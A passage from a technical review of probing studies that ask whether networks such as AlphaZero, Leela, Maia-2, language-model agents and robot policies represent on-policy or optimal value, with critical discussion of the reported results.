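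A better test would use moments when the paddle is out of position. If a perfect player could still reach the ball but this agent usually misses it, V^π is already low while V* is not.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish's evaluation

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the 20 blocks of layers that AlphaZero's policy and value heads share, so both the policy loss and the value loss had trained those layers.

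AlphaZero's value head is trained on the results of self-play games in which the program ran 800 simulations of a tree search before each move. It is therefore trained to predict the expected score of the network with search. The policy head playing alone may have a different expected score from the same position.

The main value-like target in the study was the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which is neither of these scores nor V*. It adds up scores for features of the current position, such as material, mobility and king safety, while the engine's search handles lookahead. McGrath and colleagues fitted sparse linear probes to this function using 100,000 positions from human games. The fit was very poor early in training, but after 64,000 training steps the probes reached an R² above 0.75 from the tenth block on.

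We learn more about value from the probe's errors than from how well it fits. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of errors. In all 12 where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore the capture because the search will find it. The probe's output therefore contained information about the next move that its training labels lacked, as we'd expect if the shared layers represent likely results. But a feature that only detects possible queen captures would have the same effect, and a separate probe could decode such captures accurately.

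McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, predicting the value head's output from human concepts. When they used only piece counts, the weights approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps. In a second regression, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. These regressions describe what the value head responds to, but they don't compare its output with game results or perfect play. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that using Stockfish as ground truth is an arbitrary choice. They also mention a parallel study that used a similar approach to examine human concepts in AlphaZero for Hex.

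### Leela's moves and value head

The value head of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, learns from self-play results, so its training target is an expected score. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) instead describes the engine's evaluation as the expected outcome "under optimal play". Self-play results vary between games, and *Chessformer* (2026) gives this as one reason no network could predict them with near 100% accuracy.

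The distinction changes what counts as an error. One of the consistency checks compares Leela's evaluations of a position and its mirror image. V* must be the same for both, but the expected score can differ if the engine plays one of them worse.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with tablebases on three- and four-piece endings. They tested its moves rather than its values, and counted a move as a mistake if it changed the perfect-play result. The weak network is an early training snapshot. The first two columns of results use the policy head alone.

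| Ending | Mistakes, weak policy | Mistakes, strong policy | Mistakes, strong policy with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 8.5% | 0.15% | 0.002% |
| Queen against rook | 8.9% | 0.25% | 0.003% |
| Rook against rook | 7.3% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 10.0% | 0.44% | 0.009% |

These rates suggest where V^π and V* would differ enough to compare. If each of 20 moves in a pawn ending carried the average risk, the strong policy would avoid mistakes in about 92% of games, and the weak one in about 12%. The weak network should therefore provide many more states where the two values differ, provided its layers already represent the endings well enough. The pawn ending is also a good choice because its positions divide almost equally into wins for White, wins for Black and draws. With queen against rook, the side with the queen wins 81% of positions, so a probe could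 do well just by detecting which side has the queen.

Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of the value head to future work, but they give its readings for a few positions. In one, the head gave 0.85 to a winning king move and 0.91 to a king move that only draws. The tablebase values are 1 and 0, so these readings are clearly wrong as estimates of perfect-play value. As an expected score, 0.91 could be right if Leela's opponents almost always miss the drawing defence. Playing many games from the position would show whether it is. In another position, the head gave 0.35 after a winning move and 0.01 after a drawing one. This order matches V*, but 0.35 is far from the correct value of 1.

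*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a puzzle that can be used to test Leela's value head against the optimal Bellman equation. The solution sacrifices a rook to win the opponent's queen. The value head gives the position a 20.0% chance of a win and a 71.8% chance of a loss, a score of −0.52. After the sacrifice it gives a 99.5% chance of a win, and after every other move at least a 91% chance of a loss. By these estimates, the position should be worth about 0.99 under optimal play, so the optimal residual (the head's score minus that value) is about −1.5.

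A player who found the sacrifice one time in five would score roughly −0.52. The policy head gives a losing king move a probability of 53%, so the reading looks more like the policy's own expected score than V*. But the value head was trained on games played with search, and even a short search would probably find a move rated 99.5%. The simplest explanation may be that the value head's estimate doesn't account for the sacrifice, in which case the reading is a poor estimate of both values.

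### A critic under edited game states

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested a critic by editing its input. Their PPO agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In 95.6% of states, the critic's value was higher when the agent had a diamond in front of it and the required iron pickaxe in its inventory than when the diamond, the pickaxe or both were missing. Replacing an early inventory with a late one, which signals that the agent has already collected most rewards, lowered the value in 89.1% of the tested pairs of states.

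Naderi and colleagues derived the expected orders from the rules of the game and did not measure returns after the edits. Their test shows that the critic responds to what makes a reward available. It does not show which value function the critic approximates, because V* and V^π would both rank the collectible diamond first. They also tested a critic rather than a policy network.

### Networks that predict moves

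Networks trained to predict moves could provide more direct evidence, but researchers have mostly probed them for other things. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) probes OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts Othello moves, for the contents of the 64 squares. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does the same for chess models. One of that paper's training objectives is to predict the distribution of valid continuations, which a network can learn without knowing which legal moves are good, so neither value function would help. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) focuses on the moves of Leela's policy head, but the mechanisms it finds are in layers shared with the value head.

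*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probes language models for the opponent's actual strategy and for the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium determines the perfect-play value, while the expected score depends on the actual opponent. A linear formula applied to the game's observable features predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. For the equilibrium, the formula performed at chance and the probe did much better. The models therefore seem to compute something related to perfect play, though the probe's target was a strategy and not a value.

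Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts human moves at a chosen skill rating, so its policy can be changed while the weights and the board stay the same. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) selected positions where the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. In these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% at 1800–1999. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, including threats and king safety, averaged about 96% accuracy, which typically varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings.

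For each concept, Jiao and colleagues also retrained the final linear layer to output the best move, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. At the lowest ratings, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. Much of the information needed to choose the best move is therefore linearly available even when the network is set to play badly. A general readout of V* would have to work across all concepts, but a layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions involving others, except at the lowest ratings.

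None of these probes targeted a value, but Maia-2 would suit a value probe unusually well because it takes the player's and opponent's ratings as separate inputs. Jiao and colleagues always set the two ratings equal. Raising only the opponent's rating should lower the expected score and leave V* unchanged. A drop in the probe's readout would be evidence that it tracks V^π, as long as the readout didn't also drop in positions with a forced mate in one, where the opponent's skill can't affect the result.

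## Language models and robot policies: value estimated from sampled attempts

A language model writing a proof or a robot arm pushing a plate has too many possible states to list, so researchers can't compute exact optimal values to fit a probe to. Instead, they let the model attempt each task and use the outcomes as labels. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the label is 0.75. This is a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π rather than of the optimal value, because the attempts include the model's own mistakes.

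Some studies sample a single attempt per task and label it 1 or 0. These labels are noisier, but the target is the same. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) shows that the function of the activations that predicts a binary event with the lowest squared error is the event's probability given those activations. A linear probe approximates that probability.

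### The optimal value of a problem with a checkable answer

Suppose a program checks a model's answer to a maths problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Before the model starts writing, the state is the prompt. The optimal value of the prompt is 1, because some piece of text contains the correct answer and a policy could always write that text. This is true for an olympiad problem as well as for 7 × 8, and whether the model under study solves the problem every time or once in a thousand attempts.

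V* is therefore 1 for every solvable prompt, so a readout that varies between these prompts can't be V*. An experimenter also can't compute R² for a V* probe on them, because the labels don't vary and the denominator is zero.

There are exceptions. If the reference answer is wrong or a coding problem's tests are broken, the checker may reject everything a model could write, and V* is then 0. If the environment is random, as with an unpredictable customer, even the best policy may sometimes fail. A discount factor below 1 per token (a word or part of a word) would make V* depend on the length of the shortest accepted response. That length has little to do with difficulty, since the answer to a hard maths problem can be a single number.

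V* also usually stays at 1 while the model is writing, because the best possible policy would correct a wrong step. It drops to 0 only when the model has given a wrong final answer or has too little space left to write the correct one. V^π drops as soon as the model makes a mistake that it often fails to correct, so half-finished solutions with errors are discriminating states.

The probe could still be reading a problem's general difficulty instead of V^π. Problems that are hard for one solver tend to be hard for most others, so a feature that represents general difficulty would correlate with the model's success rate without being an estimate of it.

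### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The argument changes if training penalises the model for departing from a reference model. The objective is then the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities are from the reference model's. The soft optimal value is the highest value this objective can reach on a prompt.

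Let p be the reference model's success rate on the prompt. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/τ) and then rescales all probabilities so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, the correct responses have a total weight of p·e^(1/τ) and the wrong ones 1 − p. The soft optimal value is τ times the logarithm of the sum:

V*_soft = τ · log(1 − p + p · e^(1/τ))

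With p = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the soft optimal value is 0.41, because the optimal policy succeeds 65% of the time and the penalty subtracts 0.24. With the same τ, the value is 0.72 at p = 0.5 and 0.91 at p = 0.8.

The soft optimal value and the success rate of the fully trained, soft-optimal policy both rise with p, the reference model's success rate. All three therefore put prompts in the same order, and no ranking test can tell them apart. The shapes of their curves differ only slightly. If τ = 0.5 and the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line fitted to the soft value as a function of p has an R² of 0.94.

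Checkpoints from different stages of training would help distinguish on-policy value from soft optimal value. In the example with p = 0.2, the on-policy success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.65 if training reaches the optimum, while the soft optimal value stays at 0.41 because it depends only on the reference model, the reward and τ. As τ approaches zero, the soft value approaches 1 for every prompt that the reference model can solve at all, and the original argument applies again.

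### A probe in place of a critic

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) uses a value probe during training. PPO subtracts an estimate of V^π from the reward, and it gets that estimate from a critic that is usually as large as the language model itself. GRPO instead averages the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt, which leaves fewer attempts for other prompts. The paper's method, POISE, uses a linear probe to read the estimate from the model's activations. Choi and colleagues train without a penalty for diverging from a reference model, so V* is 1 on every solvable prompt in their data.

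The probe's input includes activations from one attempt at the prompt, so its label must not include that attempt's reward. Choi and colleagues use a leave-one-out target, the average reward r of the other K − 1 attempts:

V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

Suppose five of eight attempts at a prompt succeed. Each attempt's label is the success rate of the other seven, so it is 4/7 = 0.57 for an attempt that succeeded and 5/7 = 0.71 for one that failed. Recognising a correct attempt therefore helps the probe only because correct attempts are more common on prompts that the model usually solves.

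For the language model Qwen3-4B, the probe is a ridge regression on 5,123 numbers. These are the layer 19 activations averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the same activations averaged over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three averages of the entropy of the model's predictions as it writes.

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with separately trained critics on four models and five datasets, covering maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. They measured success on new prompts as the average of eight attempts. The probe correlated more strongly with this average in 18 of the 20 comparisons and had a lower average error in 16. For Qwen3-4B on the maths dataset DAPO-Math, the correlation was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for the critic. Because averages of eight attempts are noisy, even a perfect estimate of V^π would correlate with them at only about 0.89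 if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The comparison favours the probe, though, because the critic receives only the prompt. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, a probe given only the prompt activations had a correlation of 0.569. The correlation was 0.821 with only the reasoning activations, 0.780 with only the entropy averages, 0.494 with only the response length, and 0.834 with all the internal signals together.

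The correlation of 0.569 is therefore the better measure of what the model represents about its chances before it starts. The higher figures also depend on what happened in one sampled attempt. If success rates were evenly spread, knowing only whether that attempt was correct would give a correlation of about 0.52 with the average of eight others.

### Refitting the probe as the policy changes

V^π changes as the model learns, so POISE refits its probe at every training step, using the new attempts and a buffer of recent ones. It samples two attempts per prompt and trains the probe to predict each attempt's reward from the other attempt's activations. It then subtracts this prediction from the attempt's reward. Using an attempt's own activations would bias the gradient. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the average score on seven maths benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. PPO with a full-size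 critic reached 49.3%.

In the main training run on Qwen3-4B, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps. Choi and colleagues checked the probe every 40 steps against fresh averages of eight attempts, and its accuracy stayed stable.

This stability shows that refitting works, but it could occur even if the activations didn't track the model's improvement. Suppose they represented only a fixed difficulty for each prompt. If training raised success on all prompts by similar amounts, refitting the probe's constant and slope would be enough to keep its estimates accurate.

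One could test this by predicting the late model's success rates from its own activations and, separately, from the early model's activations on the same prompts. If the activations represent V^π, the late model's activations should predict better, especially on prompts where success improved unusually much or unusually little. The test should use only prompt activations, since the late model's attempts would reveal its success directly.

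### The model's own success and human difficulty

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to 60 language models to predict two kinds of difficulty score. One kind came from students' results on the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and the other from other language models' results on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The best probes had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the scores based on students' results and 0.58 with those based on models' results.

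These figures come from different problems as well as different solvers, and neither target is the success rate of the model under study. The same is true of the training experiment. As Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with GRPO, the probe for student difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model difficulty became less accurate. As a model improves, its success rate moves away from the fixed scores of other models, so the decline is not evidence against the model representing V^π.

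Lugoloobi and Russell also shifted the same model's activations along the student-difficulty direction. Shifting them toward "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, and the model wrote shorter responses with more code. This direction probably also affects how the model writes, because changing only an estimate of success wouldn't make success more likely.

A later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, comes closer to a discriminating test because it uses both targets on the same AMC problems. One probe predicts how difficult students find a problem, and the other predicts the model's own success rate. Both use activations from before the model starts to answer. The table gives rank correlations, with a regression on the words of the problem as a baseline. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons.

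| Model | Student difficulty, probe | Own success, probe | Own success, words only | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 5 |

In every model, student difficulty is easier to decode than the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS, noisy labels may explain part of the difference. If true success rates average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect estimate has a correlation of only 0.62 with the average of five attempts. With the 50 attempts used for the Qwen models, the limit is 0.93, so noise is unlikely to explain their gap. The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 in GPT-OSS could be partly because success rates cluster near 1 as the model reasons for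 longer.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probe for the model's own success and the student difficulty scores to predict which problems GPT-OSS would get wrong by majority vote over five attempts. The probe did better at all three settings, so it isn't just a poor copy of student difficulty. Its correlation with student difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one. But the probe had the advantage of being trained on the model's results. A fairer comparison would be with a predictor trained on the same results using another source of information about the problem.

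GPT-OSS would also allow a test with the weights held fixed. More reasoning raises V^π on many problems but leaves student difficulty and V* unchanged. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each reasoning setting. If a single probe fitted across settings tracks V^π, it should give higher values at the high setting, with the largest increases on problems where longer reasoning helps most. A uniform increase could mean only that the probe reads the setting from the prompt and adds a constant.

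The same researchers also predicted whether at least one of five attempts at a coding problem would pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, this happens 83% of the time, and with more attempts the figure approaches 100% for every problem the model can solve. The on-policy value of a system with many attempts therefore approaches V*. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a baseline that used only the words of the problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for first attempts at coding tasks, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that used prompt length. This larger margin is less impressive than it looks because prompt length is a much weaker baseline than the words of the problem.

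### Predicting success from another model's activations

If a model's activations contain an estimate of its own V^π, they should predict its success better than another model's activations on the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. All probes for a given model used the same labels (whether that model answered correctly) and differed only in the source of the activations.

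On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's. The other model's activations did equally well for all three models in maths and for two of the three on factual questions. One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a representation of Llama's chances of success also predicts Qwen's fairly well.

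Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, without refitting the probes. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant for all three models. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. On maths problems, the model's own activations still had no advantage.

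Choosing questions this way puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. A probe on Llama's activations may rely on signs that Llama knows the answer, and these are misleading for predicting Qwen's success on questions where only one of the two models answers correctly. But such signs exist only if Llama's activations contain information about Llama's own success. The advantage appeared for every pair of models, so it is still evidence that at least some of the models represent something specific to their own chances of answering factual questions correctly.

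The maths result limits what we can conclude from Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe. It predicted a model's failures better than student difficulty did, but it could have been reading how hard the problem is for language models in general. That would also explain why a second model's activations work just as well. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Probes for GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy under different image conditions had a partial correlation of 0.44 using its own activations, and 0.35 and 0.33 using those of two other models. The 95% interval for the advantage of using its own activations was −0.11 to 0.28.

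In maths, much of the information about success may not exist until the model starts working on the problem. That would fit the POISE results, where reasoning activations were much more informative than prompt activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies this stage in models that run the same layers several times per token. Among answers that had not stated a result after 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the final result would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of these 412 answers were wrong. Across questions, a baseline using features of the question did about as well as the activations, but the activations still contained a signal when two answers to the same question were compared.

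That comparison within questions is closer to what we need. When two attempts answer the same question, its difficulty for students and for other models is the same, and V* is still 1 for both attempts if there is room to correct mistakes. Their V^π can differ because one attempt has started better. A feature for question difficulty can't explain a readout that distinguishes the two attempts, but a feature that detects errors in the text could.

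### Robot policies and the visible scene

In the robot study by Zhang and colleagues, V* depends on how many steps the best policy would need to succeed. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, V* is 0.82 at 20 steps from success and 0.37 at 100 steps. Both V* and V^π rise as the robot gets closer to finishing. They differ most when the robot is likely to fail at a task that a better policy could still complete.

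The table shows how well a probe on each network's best features predicted the labels in new attempts at familiar tasks.

| Source of features | Trained to choose robot actions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Yes | 0.76 |
| Pi0.5 | Yes | 0.74 |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.69 |
| CLIP | No | 0.67 |
| Random projection | No | 0.56 |
| Pi0 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper readings | No | 0.20 |
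| Time elapsed or time left | No | 0.03 |
| Identity of the task | No | 0.00 |

Much of the signal comes from the scene itself. The image encoders CLIP and DINOv2 score within 0.07 of Pi0.5, and random projections reach three quarters of its score. Pi0.5's best features came from its vision encoder, which processes the camera image before later layers compute an action. The robot models' small lead may be partly due to selection, because Zhang and colleagues report the best of several layers for these models but only one set of features each for CLIP and DINOv2.

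The probe's R² of 0.74 on Pi0.5 is no evidence that the network computes value, because a probe on CLIP, which has no policy, scores 0.67. Pi0.5 could still compute V^π from the scene, and the CLIP probe could approximate the same function from the same scene.

Pi0, an earlier model in the same line as Pi0.5, is odd because its features do worse than random projections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specialising for action removed information about the outcome. If so, a network can act without keeping a linearly readable value. But on unfamiliar tasks, even Pi0's best features, which came from its vision encoder, had an R² of only 0.07, so the loss can't have happened only in the layers that produce actions.

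The matched-pair test controls for more shortcuts. It has 4,605 pairs, and the labels in each pair differ by at least 0.20. Ten probes with different layers and random seeds ordered about 92% of the pairs correctly on average, and each got at least 89.6% right. Matching by task and time step rules out the task's identity and the elapsed time as explanations, but differences in the scene could still explain the result. If the plate is near its target in one recording and on the floor in the other, an image encoder could also order the pair correctly. All ten probes used Pi0.5, so the test doesn't show that the policy's features are better than CLIP's.

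Either value function could also pass this test, because V* and V^π are both higher when the plate is near its target. To tell them apart, experimenters would need states from which Pi0.5 usually fails but a better controller usually succeeds. They could find such states in a simulator by running both policies many times from the same starting point.

Changing the instruction gives more direct evidence about what the probe reads. If the robot has nearly put a bottle in the rack and the instruction changes to opening a drawer, both V^π and V* should fall. Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction and kept the image the same. One probe scored the original instruction 0.12 higher on average, but scored it higher in only 53.7% of pairs. The average difference was −0.08 with a different random seed and −0.02 with a different layer. The readout is therefore a poor estimate of the value of the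 instructed task. It may depend mostly on how far the visible activity has progressed, although the probes were fitted only on matching instructions.

### Choosing actions with the probe

Zhang and colleagues also used a Pi0.5 probe to choose between actions. At each decision, the policy proposed 16 action sequences, and a simulator ran the first five actions of each. If any of these short trials completed the task, the method picked the successful trial with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it put the simulator's reward and the probe score on a common scale, added them, and picked the trial with the highest total. The robot then executed the chosen trial's five actions, and the process repeated.

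On a plate-pushing task, the policy's default output succeeded in 26.7% of 300 episodes. Choosing randomly among the 16 proposals raised this to 33.7%, and choosing with the probe and simulator raised it to 44.3%. On a wine-rack task, the three rates were 35.7%, 36.0% and 44.0%. For opening a middle drawer, choosing with the probe and simulator was only 2 percentage points better than choosing randomly, which is within sampling noise.

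The 17.6-point gain on the plate task therefore includes 7 points that require neither the probe nor the simulator's evaluation. These may come from sampling different actions or from replanning after every five actions. The other 10.6 points come from the probe and the simulator together. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the simulator without the probe, so we can't tell how much the probe contributed. Short trials that complete the task are especially helpful because the simulator identifies them without estimating value.

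The simulator also predicted the result of each action. The probe scored the scene after the five actions, so it only needed to recognise a promising state. Running the same selection with a CLIP probe would show whether the policy's own features have any advantage for this purpose.

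## When the decoded value and the chosen action disagree

States where an agent acts badly are the most useful for telling V^π and V* apart. Luo and colleagues collected many such states from three language-model agents: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe often ranked the better action first when the model chose a worse one, a pattern they call value–policy dissociation.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reported an earlier version of this finding, based on what models write. In its experiments, the language model Gemma2 27B repeatedly chose between options with unknown rewards, first calculating a score for each option with a standard algorithm. The model gave the right option the highest score in 89% of its written calculations, and the paper calls the failure to act on such reasoning the "knowing-doing gap". Luo and colleagues looked for this gap in the activations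 before the model had written anything.

### How often the probe is right and the model wrong

The grid task has 1,400 maps of 5×5 squares. The agent sees only the four neighbouring squares at each step, and the prompt labels every square seen so far as free or blocked. An episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 24 steps. WebShop has 1,502 shopping tasks of up to 15 steps, with a final reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the request. An episode counts as looping if the agent alternates between two actions at least twice.

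In the grid, the probe reads the last token of the prompt and scores each of the four moves. In WebShop, it compares the activations at two product identifiers and predicts which click is better. The last four columns of the table classify the test states, or the pairs of clicks in WebShop, by whether the probe and the model's top choice were each right.

| Task and model | Success or reward | Loop rate | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
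|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.509 | 8.9% | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.250 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.293 | 29.4% | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

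Luo and colleagues stress how lopsided the disagreements are, but in the grid this follows from the probe's accuracy. The probe is right in about 98% of states, so it can be wrong while the model is right in at most about 2% of them. The "only probe right" column therefore mostly measures how often the model errs.

The probe does no worse when the model chooses badly than when it chooses well. For Qwen2.5-7B in WebShop, it is right in 86% of the pairs where the model chooses badly and 83% of those where it chooses well. If errors in the decoded value caused the bad choices, the probe should be less accurate on those pairs.

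The WebShop models choose the better click only about half the time, but this makes them look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues kept only states where the model picked at least two different products across repeated samples, so it was already undecided. They also kept every pair whose estimated values differed, however slightly. If rewards vary between continuations with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 continuations each has a standard error of about 0.09, and many close pairs will have the wrong label. The 40% dissociation rate therefore doesn't apply to shopping decisions in general.

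### Two environments, two value functions

Luo and colleagues' probe target in the grid, the shortest-path distance, is close to an optimal value, while their target in WebShop, the average over 40 continuations, is an on-policy action value. They nonetheless say the two targets don't represent "different notions of value".

On-policy and optimal value differ greatly in WebShop because the models often fail to finish. Qwen2.5-32B buys something in only 51.5% of episodes, compared with 76.0% for the 7B model, and an episode without a purchase gets no reward. The on-policy value of clicking a product therefore depends partly on whether the model will go on to buy anything, whereas the value for an optimal shopper would depend only on the products available.

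A wrong choice also means something different in each environment. In WebShop, it is the click with the lower on-policy value, so the model would do better with the other click even if it went on making its usual mistakes. In the grid, it is a move that leaves the shortest path, which could still be the better move for an agent that would go wrong on the shorter route, like the turn toward the safe corridor in the pit example.

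*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with a reference policy that has extra information mixes up two failures, not knowing and not acting on what one knows. Luo and colleagues' grid target avoids this problem because it uses only squares the agent has already seen. However, it treats every unseen square as free, which is optimistic and can be suboptimal. Suppose one route to the goal takes four steps but its third square is unseen, and another takes six steps over squares known to be free. If the unseen square is blocked, the agent finds out after two steps, walks back and takes the long route, for ten steps altogether. If the probability of a block is q, the short route takes 4 + 6q steps on average, so the long route is better once q exceeds one third, but the grid target would still count taking it as a mistake.

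### What an on-policy target would show in the grid

The loops make the choice of target especially important. Luo and colleagues' example prompts include the model's position, the goal, the known map and the neighbouring squares, but not the model's earlier moves. If the model always takes its most probable move, it will repeat that move whenever the same prompt comes up, so a loop over familiar squares will last until the step limit.

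Suppose an agent moves back and forth forever between square L, two steps from the goal, and square M, three steps away. With γ = 0.95 and a value of 1 at the goal, the optimal values of L and M are 0.90 and 0.86, but both on-policy values are 0 because the agent never reaches the goal. Under the distance target, moving from L to M is a mistake, and stepping to square N, next to the goal, is better. If the agent would go on to the goal from N, the same is true under the on-policy target, with an action value of 0.90 for N and 0 for M. But if the agent would turn back from N as well, and no other move from L would lead it to the goal, all the on-policy action values at L are 0 and the move to M is no worse than any other.

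Qwen2.5-7B fails in seven of every eight episodes, so ties in on-policy value could be common. An on-policy target would probably lower the 58.3% dissociation rate, because some of the moves now counted as mistakes would leave this agent no worse off. If the grid environment and the agent are both deterministic, one continuation per move would be enough to compute the labels.

The looping squares would also be good states for testing what a probe reads when it was fitted only where the two value functions agree. At L and M, readings near 0.9 would favour V* or a distance feature, and readings near 0 would favour V^π.

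There is some evidence that similar agents' activations predict on-policy outcomes. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict whether an agent, such as Qwen2.5-7B, would eventually fail in WebShop or TextCraft, a crafting game. In most settings the probes were informative from the first round, when the agent's visible behaviour predicted little.

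But much of that signal may be task difficulty. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that attempts two coding tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but only 0.50 within either task. In the data they studied, early predictors had a within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. An on-policy probe in the grid would therefore need to compare moves from the same state, as Luo and colleagues do in WebShop.

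Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, used linear probes to decode both kinds of label from the same activations. They trained a transformer with three million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can back up from dead ends. One label records whether the player can still reach the target without backing up, which is the optimal value for a player who can't back up. The other records whether the model's attempt ends in a correct answer, which is a one-sample estimate of V^π.

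They also compared the directions for the two labels. At the attention heads, which move information between tokens, the directions built from average activations had a cosine similarity of around 0.5, so they overlap but are not the same. This shows that researchers can compare the two targets within one model, but it doesn't show which quantity the network uses.

### The map as a rival explanation

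Luo and colleagues found that a linear probe could also decode the known map. It recovered the status of all 25 squares (free, blocked or unseen) without error in 72% to 80% of states. Guessing each square's most common status never got a whole map right. The value probe might therefore be computing distances from map information in a network that does not represent value.

A linear probe can't do all of that computation from a plain list of blocked squares, because it only adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and an obstacle's effect on the shortest path depends on where the goal and the other obstacles are. The activations must therefore already contain some combinations of these features. But a wide layer may combine map features in many ways for other reasons, and a probe can select the useful combinations.

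In reply, Luo and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the distance to the goal from every square on the map at once. They tested it on squares where known obstacles make the path longer than the Manhattan distance (the number of steps with no obstacles). The probe did much better than the Manhattan distance on these squares, and the single-move probe was also correct in states where the Manhattan distance is misleading.

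This rules out Manhattan distance as the whole explanation, but Manhattan distance is a weak baseline on the detour squares, which are by definition the squares where it is wrong. Any detour on such a grid adds at least two steps, so the baseline's average error there is at least 2. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network would be stronger baselines.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) suggests another test. It calls a quantity strongly decodable if a probe still works, without refitting, after the experimenter changes the inputs that the quantity depends on. Luo and colleagues built pairs of grid prompts that differ only in whether one square is free or blocked, so they could have checked whether the change in the readout matches the change in the shortest path.

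*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that probes on the same gridworld activations predicted the agent's own moves with 45.4% test accuracy and a planner's optimal moves with 96.0%. This difference doesn't establish that the agent computes optimal values, because the planner's moves follow a fixed rule, while the agent's moves were sampled and therefore partly random. No probe can predict that randomness.

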